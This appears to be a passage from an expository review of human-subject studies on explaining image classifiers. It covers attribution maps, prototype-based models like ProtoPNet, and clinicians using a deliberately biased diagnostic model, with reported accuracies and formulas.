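Either fault lowers an explanation's score on a prediction test, but a simplification can score well if it keeps what decides the answer. In the toy horse classifier, a tag alone is enough for the answer "horse", but a mane alone is not. The rule "horse whenever there is a tag" therefore predicts every answer correctly, even though it leaves out the mane. The equally simple rule "horse whenever there is a mane" gets some answers wrong.

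### The three tasks

Each task had two possible labels and a different purpose:

- **Husky or wolf.** As in the original husky-and-wolf study, the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The purpose was to detect a bias.
- **Leaves.** The classifier separated two plant families whose leaves people cannot tell apart by shape, so the clues lay in details such as the veins or the edge of the leaf. The purpose was to learn a strategy that non-experts do not know.
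- **Kit fox or red fox.** A network trained on ImageNet often confused these two animals. The purpose was to understand its mistakes.

In the two animal tasks, the classifier misclassified half of the pictures participants saw. Someone who ignored the classifier and always named the right animal would therefore have predicted only 50% of its answers correctly.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Six groups also saw attribution maps while studying, and each group's maps came from a different method. A baseline group saw only the pictures and answers. A control group saw maps of the parts of a picture that tend to draw attention, which do not depend on the classifier. The experiment included this group because any map might make people look at the pictures more carefully.

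Participants saw no maps while predicting, because a map can reveal the answer. They could look back at the five pictures they had just studied, so they did not have to rely on memory. Each person was in only one group, which avoids the problem in the original study, where the same students saw the pictures twice.

### The Utility score

The Utility score compares people who studied explanations with people who did not:

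$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's label for a new picture $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ pictures with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied the same pictures without explanations. The formula does not include the correct label, so correctly predicting the classifier's mistakes also raises a person's score.

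In the husky-and-wolf task, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the answers in the three rounds. The baseline group predicted 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. The three ratios are

$$\frac{77.6}{55.7} = 1.39, \qquad \frac{85.7}{66.2} = 1.29, \qquad \frac{84.1}{62.9} = 1.34,$$

and their average, 1.34, is Grad-CAM's overall Utility. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. The overall scores were:

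| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than the baseline for huskies and wolves, as were plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients for leaves. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method because it helped in both tasks. They also conclude from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. However, the differences are small, and the control group did slightly better than the baseline on leaves.

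Utility is a ratio, so it understates the benefit for leaves. The baseline group already predicted 75% of the classifier's answers on average, so even perfect predictions would have given a Utility of only 1.33. Plain gradients closed 39% of the gap between the baseline and perfect prediction for leaves, while Grad-CAM closed 54% for huskies and wolves.

The best method also depended on the size of the visual evidence. Plain gradients tied for last on huskies and wolves and for first on leaves. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* suggests in an appendix that gradient maps break a large region, such as a snowy background, into scattered specks that people do not recognise as one thing. Grad-CAM draws a smooth patch, which suits a background but is too coarse to pick out the veins of a leaf.

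### Faithfulness and usefulness

Colin and colleagues first tested whether the faithfulness of the maps explained these results. They measured faithfulness by removing the highest-ranked pixels. Faithfulness did not predict Utility, and some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful. Two other measures of faithfulness did not predict Utility any better.

People may still learn better from faithful maps than from unfaithful ones, because the six methods also differ in how their maps look, which could hide an effect of faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the look the same and varied only the accuracy. They showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each graph contained a peak or a valley that decided its class, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A highlighted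 region marked the place, but for some groups of participants the researchers moved it partly off target. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more with the highlighting still visible.

| Share of the highlighted region that was on target | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

People who guessed would be right 50% of the time. The accuracy of the explanations clearly affected people's predictions in this experiment, although the difference between 100% and 85% accurate explanations was not statistically significant. Below 70%, people's predictions were already so close to guessing that they could not get much worse. Real attribution methods may differ too little in faithfulness for the effect to show, or they may differ in ways that people do not notice. A misplaced highlight on a graph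 is also a simpler kind of error than a noisy heatmap of a photograph.

Colin and colleagues next tested whether some maps were too complex. They measured each map's complexity by its file size when compressed as a JPEG. Simpler maps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but the result for leaves was inconclusive. The fox maps were no more complex than the others, so complexity cannot explain why they failed.

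### Where the classifier looks and what it uses

The third hypothesis is that the maps failed because they show where the evidence is, but not what the classifier uses there, such as the shape of a fox's ears. This matters less when the highlighted regions look obviously different, as snow and grass do.

To test this, Colin and colleagues cut out the regions that the maps highlighted for each of the two labels and used a neural network to estimate how similar the regions would look to people. The similarity scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves, and from 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. Across all methods and tasks, Utility was lower when the regions looked more alike. The team suggests that attribution maps may stop helping above a certain level of similarity, however faithful they are.

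There is at least one exception. For leaves, the regions from Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.41, as high as any score for the foxes, yet this method significantly improved people's predictions. The fox task also differs from the husky task because the background alone explains most of what the biased husky classifier does, while the fox classifier's mistakes may follow no rule that anyone could learn from 15 pictures.

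A more direct test is to show people what the classifier uses and see whether they predict its outputs better. *CRAFT* (2022) describes a method that breaks a network's activations into concepts. It illustrates each concept with small crops from several pictures and can add a map of where the concept appears. The researchers tested the method on the same three tasks and compared new participants with the original baseline group.

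| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CRAFT, crops only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, crops and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

People who saw both crops and maps predicted up to 97.3% of the biased classifier's answers in a round, so it can help to show both what the classifier uses and where. But the crops did not help with the foxes, the task where Colin and colleagues thought this information was missing. Perhaps the crops did not isolate the fine details that separate one fox from the other, or perhaps no short explanation can make those mistakes predictable. Showing concepts is also not enough by itself. ACE, an earlier concept method, scored only 1.15 for huskies and wolves, well below Grad-CAM.

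### Predicting without knowing the rule

Baer and colleagues' experiment also tests the idea that prediction shows understanding. Of the 51 people whose highlighting was fully accurate, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 classes correctly. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 of these 23 named the peaks and valleys. Nine described a different pattern, and two reported none.

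Some of them may have learned the pattern without being able to describe it, since a pattern in an abstract graph is hard to put into words. Others may have found a trick that worked on these graphs but would fail on different ones.

The other 28 people did not reach that score, although the highlighting always marked the right place. They still had to work out what to look for there, the same difficulty that Colin and colleagues describe for attribution maps. People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the group with 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

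### Limits of the experiment

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded anyone who failed a practice session, a quiz about the instructions or an attention check. This left 723 people, or about 30 in each group for each task. The results therefore describe attentive people who had already shown that they could read a heatmap. An engineer or a botanist might get more from the same maps, or prefer different ones.

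Having only two labels also makes prediction easier. One difference between the backgrounds is enough to separate huskies from wolves, but it would not be enough to predict when a network with 1,000 labels would answer "wolf". The classifiers were convolutional networks, and the six attribution methods date from 2018 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about vision transformers or newer explanations.

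Later evidence suggests that the task matters more than the choice of explanation method. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a 2025 systematic review of studies of attribution maps, found that the maps helped more often when people had to judge the AI than when they had to judge the image. The AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the explanation method had surprisingly little effect. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three attribution methods using people's ratings, their performance on tasks and mathematical measures. According to Baer and colleagues, which method came out best depended on the kind of evaluation.

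### Bird parts and sketches

Researchers have recently tested other forms of explanation, but rarely with such a strict prediction task. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) built a vision transformer that processes each part of a bird separately, so that the rest of the picture cannot affect a part's score. The explanation shows each part beside the same part in a training picture and gives the part's percentage contribution.

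In a pilot study, 33 people saw four explanations of one bird photograph, each for a different species, and picked the one they thought was for the true species. Their choice matched the classifier's answer in 51.5% of cases with the new explanations and 38.4% with Grad-CAM, compared with 25% for guessing. Tomczyk and colleagues call this simulatability, although participants were trying to identify the bird rather than predict the classifier, and they could see the explanations while choosing. When people judged whether a single answer was correct, Grad-CAM did better, at 64.6% against 53.4%.

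*ConEx* (2026) describes a simpler test of concept explanations. Its 58 participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted, chose the best match from five candidate explanations, and described the concepts they recognised in one or two words. This tests whether people see the same thing in an explanation, which they need to do before they can use it to make predictions.

Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, replaced heatmaps with line drawings. Their system explains a classifier of facial expressions in three steps:

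1. Predict facial movements, such as a raised eyebrow, and locate them in the photograph.
2. Extract lines from the photograph and keep those in the important regions.
3. Redraw them as 24 curved strokes, and adjust the strokes until the drawing resembles both the photograph and the predicted label, as judged by a network trained on pictures and text.

In a timed study, 176 people saw sketches, heatmaps or photographs for a fraction of a second, then named the expression and the facial movements. At 33 milliseconds, they agreed with the classifier's label more often after seeing a sketch than after seeing the photograph. With more time, they recalled more of the relevant movements from the sketches than from the heatmaps, even when the heatmaps were combined with the photographs.

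Zhang and colleagues say that this is not a test of whether people can predict the classifier. They also describe the sketches as rationalisations, since a separate process draws them after the classifier has made its decision. This process adjusts the strokes to fit the predicted label, so a drawing may look happy partly because the label was "happy". A viewer could name the right expression from the drawing without learning how the classifier would label another face.

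## An experiment in which people judged the classifier's answers

People who use a classifier usually need to know whether its answer is right, and being able to predict the answer does not tell them that. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people judge answers. Nearly 1,000 participants saw explanations from four methods: the post-hoc method Grad-CAM, and BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which are classifiers designed to be readable. With all four, participants believed more than half of the wrong answers they saw.

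### The argument for readable classifiers

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. If a separate explanation matched the original model completely, it could replace the model. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong 10% of the time, users cannot tell whether it is wrong in a given case.

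Like Colin and colleagues, Rudin objects that attribution maps show only which parts of an image a network uses. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same. Someone who saw only the husky map might have found it convincing.

Rudin rejects as a myth many researchers' belief that readable models are less accurate. She argues that the same data usually allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that at least one of them is probably readable. Most of her evidence comes from tables of meaningful data, such as criminal records. For pictures, the main example is ProtoPNet.

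The argument about separate explanations applies more to LIME, which trains a second model, than to Grad-CAM, which uses the network's own gradients and feature maps. The objection about missing information applies to both.

### How the three readable classifiers work

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built ProtoPNet to recognise 200 bird species by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes, which are stored patches from training photographs. Convolutional layers first turn the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors. The network then computes a similarity score for each prototype:

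$$g_j = \max_{z}\; \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $z$ is the vector at one position in the grid, $p_j$ is the prototype's vector, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The similarity rises as the two vectors get closer, and the maximum keeps only the best match in the photograph. The score for a label is a weighted sum of these similarities.

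Suppose a small ProtoPNet has two prototypes for "horse" and two for "car". Each counts with a weight of 1 towards its own label and 0 towards the other, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. For one photograph, the results might be:

| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mane | 0.1 | 2.30 | Horse |
| Hoof | 0.5 | 1.08 | Horse |
| Wheel | 1 | 0.68 | Car |
| Headlight | 4 | 0.22 | Car |

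"Horse" scores 3.38 and "car" scores 0.90, so the answer is "horse". In a real example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 for similarity to a stored head and 4.392 for similarity to a stored wing.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes so that each photograph has a patch close to a prototype of its own species and no patch close to a prototype of another species. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that people can look at it. The third adjusts the final weights. On cropped photographs, ProtoPNet was between 3.5 points less accurate and 2.9 points more accurate than the ordinary networks it was based on.

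*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, explains that researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable because its answer depends only on the prototypes, its final step is a simple weighted sum, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the training pictures. The design guarantees the weighted sum, but only an experiment can show whether people find the prototypes meaningful.

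BagNet scores small regions of a picture separately and draws a heatmap of the evidence for each label. It then adds up the values in each heatmap and picks the label with the highest total. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree. At each branching point, it checks whether a prototype is present in the picture and follows one of two branches, until it reaches a species.

### Two ways to judge an answer

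In the agreement task, participants saw one answer with its explanation and said how confident they were that the answer was right. Kim and colleagues used this task to measure how readily people believe an answer that comes with an explanation.

In the distinction task, participants saw four possible answers for the same picture, each with its own explanation, and had to choose the correct answer. This was the main test, because comparing four explanations makes it harder to accept the first one that looks reasonable.

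The researchers hid the names of the labels in both tasks so that someone who recognised a dog could not simply choose "dog" without looking at the explanations. They also used photographs of bird species that most people cannot tell apart, and tested Grad-CAM and BagNet on ImageNet as well. Without names, a group that saw no explanations would have had no basis for choosing, so the researchers compared the results with guessing. The drawback of hiding the names is that people who use a classifier normally see its answer and can combine the explanation with what they know.

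Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 people each, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The results for birds were:

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong answers that people believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Correct choice out of four, when the classifier was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
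| Correct choice out of four, when the classifier was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |

When the ImageNet studies are included, participants believed about 60% of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for reasons to accept what you have been told. That is plausible for Grad-CAM, but participants believed 53.6% of ProtoPNet's wrong answers, which is close to the 50% that guessing would give. They also believed ProtoPNet's right answers more often than its wrong ones by about 20 points, compared with 5 for Grad-CAM and 3 for ProtoTree. ProtoPNet's explanations therefore gave some useful information about whether an answer was right, but not enough to rely on.

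On the distinction task, people chose the correct answer about 40% of the time on average across methods and both picture collections, where guessing would give 25%. With Grad-CAM, they chose the correct bird 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they still identified the classifier's answer 53.6% of the time. The maps showed people which answer the classifier favoured, but this helped them choose the correct bird only when the classifier was right.

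The result for BagNet is stronger evidence against the idea that a readable design is enough. To find BagNet's answer, participants only had to pick the heatmap with the most red and the least blue. They did so in 50.4% of cases when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, because the heatmaps for the leading labels looked too similar for people to apply the rule reliably.

### Simplifying ProtoPNet and ProtoTree

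A full ProtoPNet explanation of one answer contains ten prototypes, the photographs they came from, heatmaps of the matching regions, similarity scores and weights. After pilot studies, Kim and colleagues removed most technical details and mainly showed pairs of prototypes and matching regions.

The researchers simplified ProtoTree even more. The tree for the 200 bird species has 511 branching points, and a single answer can take ten decisions, which overwhelmed people in the pilot studies. In the distinction task, participants therefore saw the model's earlier decisions and made only the last two themselves, which left four possible species. They still chose correctly only 33.8% of the time. They understood decision trees, since they scored 86.5% on questions about a simple one, so they probably had trouble deciding whether a prototype was present in the photograph.

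These changes weaken the main argument for built-in explanations, which is that they show the classifier's actual calculation. The full explanation was faithful but too complicated for people to use, and the simplified one omitted the scores and weights they would need to add up the evidence and check the answer.

### What counts as similar

ProtoPNet's explanations take the form "this looks like that", so they make sense only if people see the resemblance. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the matching region, and compared their ratings with the model's scores. For ProtoTree, there was almost no correlation between the two (0.06).

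They found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either, but this evidence is weaker. The reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, match those from a comparison of only ten data points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) found the same problem in a larger study, *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, which tested six prototype models on images of birds, cars, and wild and domestic cats and dogs. They criticised *HIVE* for hiding the similarity scores and for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale. They also thought ProtoPNet's rectangles were misleading, because a rectangle can include part of a bird when the network responded to the background beside it. In their own study, they outlined the region the network responded to and gave people simpler choices.

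| | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | TesNet | ProtoPool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes that people found acceptable | 65.5% | 89.6% | 95.2% | 61.1% |
| Prototypes that people found similar to the matching region | 40.4% | 35.0% | 43.0% | 31.7% |
| Model's answers that people predicted correctly | 96.0% | – | 92.9% | 48.8% |

TesNet and ProtoPool are later variants of ProtoPNet. TesNet did best of the six on this measure, but people still saw a resemblance in fewer than half of the pairs.

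The 96.0% for ProtoPNet does not necessarily contradict this, because the prediction task did not require people to see any resemblance. Participants saw ten prototypes, each with a similarity score and a class number, and could work out the answer from those numbers. Davoodi and colleagues had also left out pictures for which ten prototypes were not enough to reproduce the model's answer. The result shows that people can follow the final sum when they see the scores, even without knowing why the network gives two patches a high similarity score.

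The mismatch arises because a ProtoPNet learns to put a picture closer to the prototypes of the right label than to those of the others, whether or not people would see the resemblance. In the small example above, the squared distance to the mane prototype could rise from 0.1 to 0.5 and "horse" would still have the higher score, 2.16 to 0.90. Davoodi and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained TesNet with one prototype for each of seven kinds of animal. It was about 88% accurate, although the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

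### The accuracy people would give up

At the end of each *HIVE* study, participants said how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to one with explanations. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, such as identifying birds. They wanted 8.2 points for a medium-risk use, such as an automatic grocery checkout, and 10.9 points for a high-risk use, such as a self-driving car.

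ProtoPNet loses at most 3.5 points of accuracy, which is well within these limits. But the question was hypothetical, and people wanted the most extra accuracy in exchange for giving up explanations in the situations where believing a wrong answer would be most dangerous. Their preference for explanations isn't evidence that the explanations would protect them.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that 50 people per study is a small sample and that bird experts might use the explanations differently. Individual results also varied widely. The study therefore leaves open whether readable designs can work.

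### Finding and removing bad prototypes

Researchers who build prototype models reply that a readable model lets people find its faults and correct them. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, a group that includes Rudin, developed a tool for this called Proto-RSet. It keeps the prototypes fixed and describes all the sets of final weights that would work almost equally well:

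$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^\top H (w - w^*) \leq \theta - \ell(w^*)$$

Here $w^*$ is the best set of weights, $\ell(w^*)$ is its training error (including a penalty on the weights), $\theta$ is the largest error the user allows, and $H$ describes how quickly the error grows as the weights move away from the best ones. To remove prototype $j$, the tool searches for weights that satisfy this condition with $w_j = 0$. If there are none, it warns the user that removing the prototype would make the model too inaccurate.

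To test the tool, Donnelly and colleagues put coloured squares on the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species. They then asked 31 people recruited online to remove every prototype that showed only a square. The participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average, and the model's accuracy fell by only half a point. This supports the claim that people without training in machine learning can correct such a model, although these participants knew what to look for.

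The researchers' own test on photographs of skin lesions was more realistic. They wanted to remove ten of 21 prototypes because these highlighted something other than the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. When they removed the tenth despite the tool's warning, accuracy fell to 57.9%, because the model relied on a cue that the explanation had revealed as suspicious.

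Another approach is to change the prototypes. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users flagged prototypes that seemed to mix two concepts and sorted each one's example patches into two groups. The system then split each flagged prototype in two, and the users judged whether the new prototypes were more consistent.

### Newer models whose explanations form the answer

Other recent designs make explanations add up to the answer without comparing patches with stored pictures. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built a network whose later layers receive only the strengths of concepts that it has learned without labels. Each layer works like a table of weights that changes with the picture, so the whole calculation for one picture reduces to a sum:

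$$S_c = \sum_k \text{Contribution}_k^c$$

$S_c$ is the score for label $c$, and each term is the amount that concept $k$ added to it. In a photograph of a school bus, the concept "yellow" contributed 4.3% of the score. The strength of each concept is a sum of contributions from pixels, so the map of a concept is also exact. In a user study, people found these concepts easier to interpret than those of earlier methods.

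Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) use a similar sum over pixels in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*. Their networks, called PiNets, compute a separate coefficient for every pixel of each picture, multiply it by the pixel's value and add up the results. Lobet and Chiaromonte call an explanation "aligned" if it directly produces the answer in this way. This differs from alignment with the evidence the classifier's makers intended it to use.

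The experiments also show why it is not enough for an explanation to be part of the calculation. On pictures of simple shapes, one PiNet classified accurately although its coefficients located the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. An earlier part of the network had apparently already computed the answer, and the coefficients merely passed it on without revealing anything about the evidence. PiNets with a different decoder, the part that produces the coefficients, located the shapes much better.

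*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of similarity more directly. Its model assigns every position in a picture to exactly one of 1,024 learned concepts, such as a wheel, and uses at most 16 concepts per picture. It also records how each concept looks in that picture, for example the type of wheel. A simple classifier using this description reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for one using the original network's features.

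The researchers asked 120 people to look at examples of a concept and choose which of four regions in a new picture matched it. Participants chose correctly 69% of the time with the researchers' method, 60% with PIP-Net, an earlier prototype model, and 53% with CFM, another concept method. This is progress on the weakness that *HIVE* found, but people still chose wrongly almost a third of the time, and the task did not test whether they could tell the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones.

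The final step in DisParQ is also harder to interpret than ProtoPNet's weighted sum, because another small transformer combines the concepts. Pardyl and colleagues therefore measure a concept's importance by removing it and recording how much the label's score falls.

People still have difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones when explanations use prototypes. *EPIC* (2025), which adds prototypes to networks that are already trained, reports that its explanations helped people recognise right answers, but people again had trouble recognising wrong ones. Professional experience may not solve the problem. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues gave ten clinicians a prototype model for estimating the age of a fetus. The model's predictions clearly reduced the clinicians' errors, but adding the explanations made no significant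 further difference.

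## Clinicians shown attribution maps from a biased diagnostic model

The lay participants in *HIVE* believed most of the wrong answers they saw, but they had little knowledge of their own to check the explanations against. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether attribution maps would help clinicians, who do have such knowledge, notice that a diagnostic model was biased. The maps made little difference to the clinicians' accuracy, which fell by 11.3 percentage points with the biased model's predictions alone and by 9.1 points with maps as well.

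### The vignette study

The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. In an online survey, each read nine short case descriptions (vignettes) of patients with acute respiratory failure. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have several of these at once. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and the clinicians judged how likely each of the three causes was.

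Each clinician judged two patients without help, six with a model's predictions, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six patients and from a biased model for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see attribution maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The study's registration, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models. Each participant saw one of them:

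- One always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over.
- One always rated heart failure as highly likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- One always rated COPD as highly likely when the X-ray had gone through a certain image filter.

The predictions for the other two diseases came from the standard model. The biases resemble shortcuts that networks have learned from real chest X-rays, but here the researchers made sure that the maps would expose them. Under the biased model, the maps highlighted regions unrelated to the disease. For patients over 80, for example, they highlighted low bone density, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these maps obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model.

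### Accuracy in each condition

| | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the clinicians who saw maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps may have had no effect, or they may have recovered more than half of the loss, but not all of it. With the standard model, the clinicians who saw maps gained a further 1.5 points, which is too little to credit to the maps given the width of the intervals.

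Most of the drop came from lower specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. This fits the design, because the biased models produced false alarms and the clinicians followed them.

The survey differed from hospital work in that its participants were younger than average and half of the vignettes that included a model used a biased one.

### Why the maps did not protect clinicians

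To benefit from such a map, a clinician has to see that the bright region lies on bone, recognise that bone is not evidence of pneumonia, and conclude that the prediction may be wrong. The map directly helps only with the first step. It also doesn't show that the model is using the bones to estimate the patient's age. Colin and colleagues suspected the same limit in their fox task.

Many participants had little reason to take the last step, since 66.7% did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. This may explain part of the result, but the researchers did not test whether informing people would have helped. A warning might not have been enough, because in the earlier test with planted faults, people who had been warned still did not reject the faulty dog classifier after seeing SmoothGrad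 maps.

Clinicians may also pay too little attention to the maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies with medical staff. It cites an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians did not look at explanations more when the AI's advice was unsafe.

### Whether real maps look wrong when the answer is wrong

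Jabbour's team designed maps that looked wrong whenever the model was biased. A map from a real classifier can warn a clinician only if it tends to look worse when the answer is wrong. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether maps do this, without involving clinicians. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then examined 303,768 decisions by each network on images from that hospital and others in the United States and Vietnam.

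They measured how strongly a map concentrates on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the chest region covers}}$$

If the chest region covers half of the image and contains 80% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.6. A map with evenly spread attribution has an $E$ of 1. The researchers then tested how well $E$ separates the network's correct positive findings from its false alarms. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct finding has a higher $E$ than a randomly chosen false alarm, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For comparison, it also gives this probability for the network's confidence, measured as the distance between the network's score and the threshold for reporting a finding.

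| Convolutional network with Grad-CAM | Concentration on the chest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Second American hospital | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Vietnamese hospitals | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The maps clearly helped distinguish false alarms from correct findings only in the Vietnamese data, and the network's confidence was more useful even there. In that data, 56.6% of the network's positive findings were false alarms. Keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3%. A method adjusted at the training hospital to combine confidence with the maps did slightly worse in Vietnam than the same method without the maps.

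$E$ is a crude measure, because a map can score well even if it highlights the wrong part of the chest, which a radiologist might notice. But the result makes it less likely that clinicians could catch most errors by checking whether a map looks sensible.

### Studies in which explanations helped

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions in chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with attribution maps than with the AI's answer alone. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, which is what Jabbour's team had hoped to see.

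In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% when they saw the AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on diseased cases and accuracy on healthy cases. After adding the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

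*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, in which 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised doctors and trainees read the same 50 head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. They did this in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with its prediction, and once with its prediction and annotations on the scan. The annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult scans with bleeding.

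The version published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026 reports that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, compared with no AI. For example, this would raise a doctor's accuracy from 75% (odds of 3 to 1) to about 85% (5.5 to 1). The 1.84 figure combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, so it does not show how much the annotations added.

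That distinction also matters when reading reviews. Ud Din and colleagues count 23 of 34 studies as showing that explanations improved decisions, including the study of neurosurgeons that Jin and colleagues later reanalysed. The neurosurgeons' accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's answer alone, and 88.5% with the answer and SmoothGrad maps. The 0.8-point difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

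### The form of the explanation

A doctor can check an annotation that marks a bleed by looking at that spot, but an attribution map describes the classifier rather than the patient, and it may highlight a large area without identifying what is there. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, seven radiologists judged such maps and complained that the highlights were too broad and generic. Five of them fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

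*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) compared several forms of explanation. For each, physicians saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. A box around the suspicious region with a written report worked best, but even then 32% of the physicians' diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Across all forms, physicians trusted half of the AI's false diagnoses.

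Ud Din and colleagues describe a breast cancer experiment in which 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed.

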